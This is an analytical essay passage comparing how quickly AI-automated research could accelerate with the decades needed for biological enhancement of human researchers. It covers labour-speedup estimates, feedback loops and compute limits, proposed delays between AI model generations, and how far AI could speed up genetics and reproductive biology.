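Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistants don't add any. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about 7 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is a labour speedup of about 10 times. Informal reports from Anthropic staff suggest about 12.

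That is far above the 2.8 calculated from the amount of code. The code figure is several months older and assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the true number could have been higher by October. But if experiments matter less than Cotra assumes, a smaller increase in labour would double the pace.

### Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If AI systems now do a thousandth as much research as people, and their research effort grows 25-fold a year, they will catch up in just over two years. A year after that, people and AI together will be doing 13 times as much research as when AI caught up. Starting from a millionth instead of a thousandth would add only about two years.

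This argument works even if AI doesn't speed up its own development, as long as current trends continue until AI can replace human researchers and the extra research effort leads to progress. Both conditions are open to doubt. The paper projects that the largest training runs will grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade. Shortages of chips or data could also stop this growth. Allowing for another 1,000-fold gain from better methods, the paper projects that effective computing power will grow about 5-fold a year over the decade, which is slower than the current rate of at least 10-fold but still very fast.

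Improvements in AI could also make later improvements come faster. Suppose each improvement makes research *s* times faster, and the next improvement takes *k* times as much work. Each improvement then takes *k/s* times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *s* is greater than *k*.

Suppose the first generation of AI systems takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each new generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the first four take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and later ones keep getting shorter. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the first three take 12, 15 and 19 months, so progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much the work grows or how much each generation speeds up research well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

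Even in the first case, the steps can't shrink forever. If every improvement needs at least two months of computing, cleverer researchers can't shorten it further. The example reaches this minimum after about three and a half years and then continues at one improvement every two months. The minimum for human enhancement is about 25 years, so the number of feedback cycles in a century stays small in the H/T model, however clever the enhanced researchers are.

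Developers can partly get around the minimum time between generations by running several experiments at once or testing ideas on small models first. But both take computing power, and chip production can't double in a few months. Even a million tireless researchers would make slow progress if they had to share the same limited supply of chips, which is the best argument against a very sudden takeoff in AI.

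Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes another extrapolation in which AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.

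Both forecasts rely heavily on about a year of data, which could also fit a one-off doubling in the pace of progress with no further acceleration. Cotra has a good reason to expect more than that. Ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at double speed, and a doubling that lasts is a sign that its help is still growing. This doesn't show that the help will grow fast enough to make each step shorter than the last. The feedback has begun, but it is much too early to know how strong it will become.

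### Delays measured in weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow AI development. One suggestion is that after a company develops a much more capable model, it wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make later ones more capable. This would deliberately lengthen the feedback cycle, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version.

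A childhood has the same effect as such a waiting period, because it delays the work that an enhanced researcher can do. But 25 years is 100 to 150 times as long as the wait Amodei proposes, and about 650 times as long as the one Anthropic is trying.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The essay calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on further training anyway. Another thought the announcement amounted to more than a delay, because the company was also making other sacrifices, such as moving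 a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

The AI Futures Project, which has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, modelled the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026) reports the median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
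|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities far less, by only two or three days in the model's estimate, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so pretraining can use any new findings when it starts.

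These forecasts are highly uncertain, and Lifland wants much longer delays, but they give a sense of how much shorter the relevant timescales are in AI than in biological enhancement. People who study AI argue about whether a few weeks are enough to matter, while a six-week delay in an enhancement programme would add less than half a per cent to the 31 years needed for ten rounds of laboratory selection and the childhood that follows.

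### What AI can speed up in biology

AI could also help with enhancement itself. Amodei started out as a biologist and joined the field of AI in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research. Anthropic now lets approved biomedical organisations use Mythos 5.2, a version of its most powerful released model that has fewer restrictions on biology. AI is already good at the programming and statistics that genomics requires. One customer quoted on Anthropic's page about the Opus models compares Claude's work on genomics to that of a "careful scientist", though a testimonial chosen by the seller is weak evidence.

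*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will bring the fastest progress in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. By the same logic, AI should help more with genetic prediction than with making eggs and sperm.

Much of the data for better polygenic scores already exists, in studies that hold the DNA and health records of hundreds of thousands of people. AI could look for the variants that actually cause differences in a trait, so that scores would lose accuracy more slowly over rounds of selection. But it can't extract information that the data don't contain. If a study gave its participants only a short and unreliable reasoning test, researchers would have to test more people.

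Each experiment in making eggs in the laboratory may take six months. A team that needed ten attempts, one after another, to find a working method would take five years. If AI helped the team choose better experiments and the fourth attempt succeeded, the work would take two years. Robots could also run many variations side by side, but each egg would still take six months to grow unless somebody found a faster method.

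The next table applies such savings to the optimistic schedule used earlier, in which laboratories can make working eggs and sperm by 2032.

| What AI speeds up | Eggs and sperm available | Ten rounds finished | First researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2032 | 2038 | 2064 |
| Gamete research, twice as fast from now on | 2029 | 2035 | 2061 |
| The same, and rounds of 3 months instead of 7 | 2029 | 2032 | late 2057 |
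| Everything before pregnancy, finished today | 2026 | 2026 | late 2052 |

In the last row, AI solves every problem in genetics and reproductive biology overnight, and the first enhanced researchers still arrive almost 26 years later. Safety testing would make the wait longer. An AI might predict from cell and animal studies whether a child would be healthy, but someone would eventually have to check the prediction by watching children grow up. AI tutors might shorten education by a few years.

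Faster science would have a larger effect on the enhancements themselves. An earlier example assumed that ordinary research adds 0.3 IQ points a year to the gain available to newly conceived children. If AI brought a century of progress in a decade, and genetics kept up, that gain would grow by 3 points a year, fast enough to make Sparrow's worry about people becoming obsolete realistic. But this progress would come from AI while the first enhanced people were still at school, so they would have done almost none of the research, and might have little to add by the time they were ready to help.

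AI could remove the wait for children to grow up only by changing the biology. The most likely way is to enhance adults, but AI would have to find a safe way to deliver gene edits to billions of brain cells, and the edits would have to work in a grown brain. Making children mature faster would be much harder to justify. A child who matured in ten years might miss experiences the brain needed, and parents could not know whether the child would also age quickly until others who had matured that fast had grown old.
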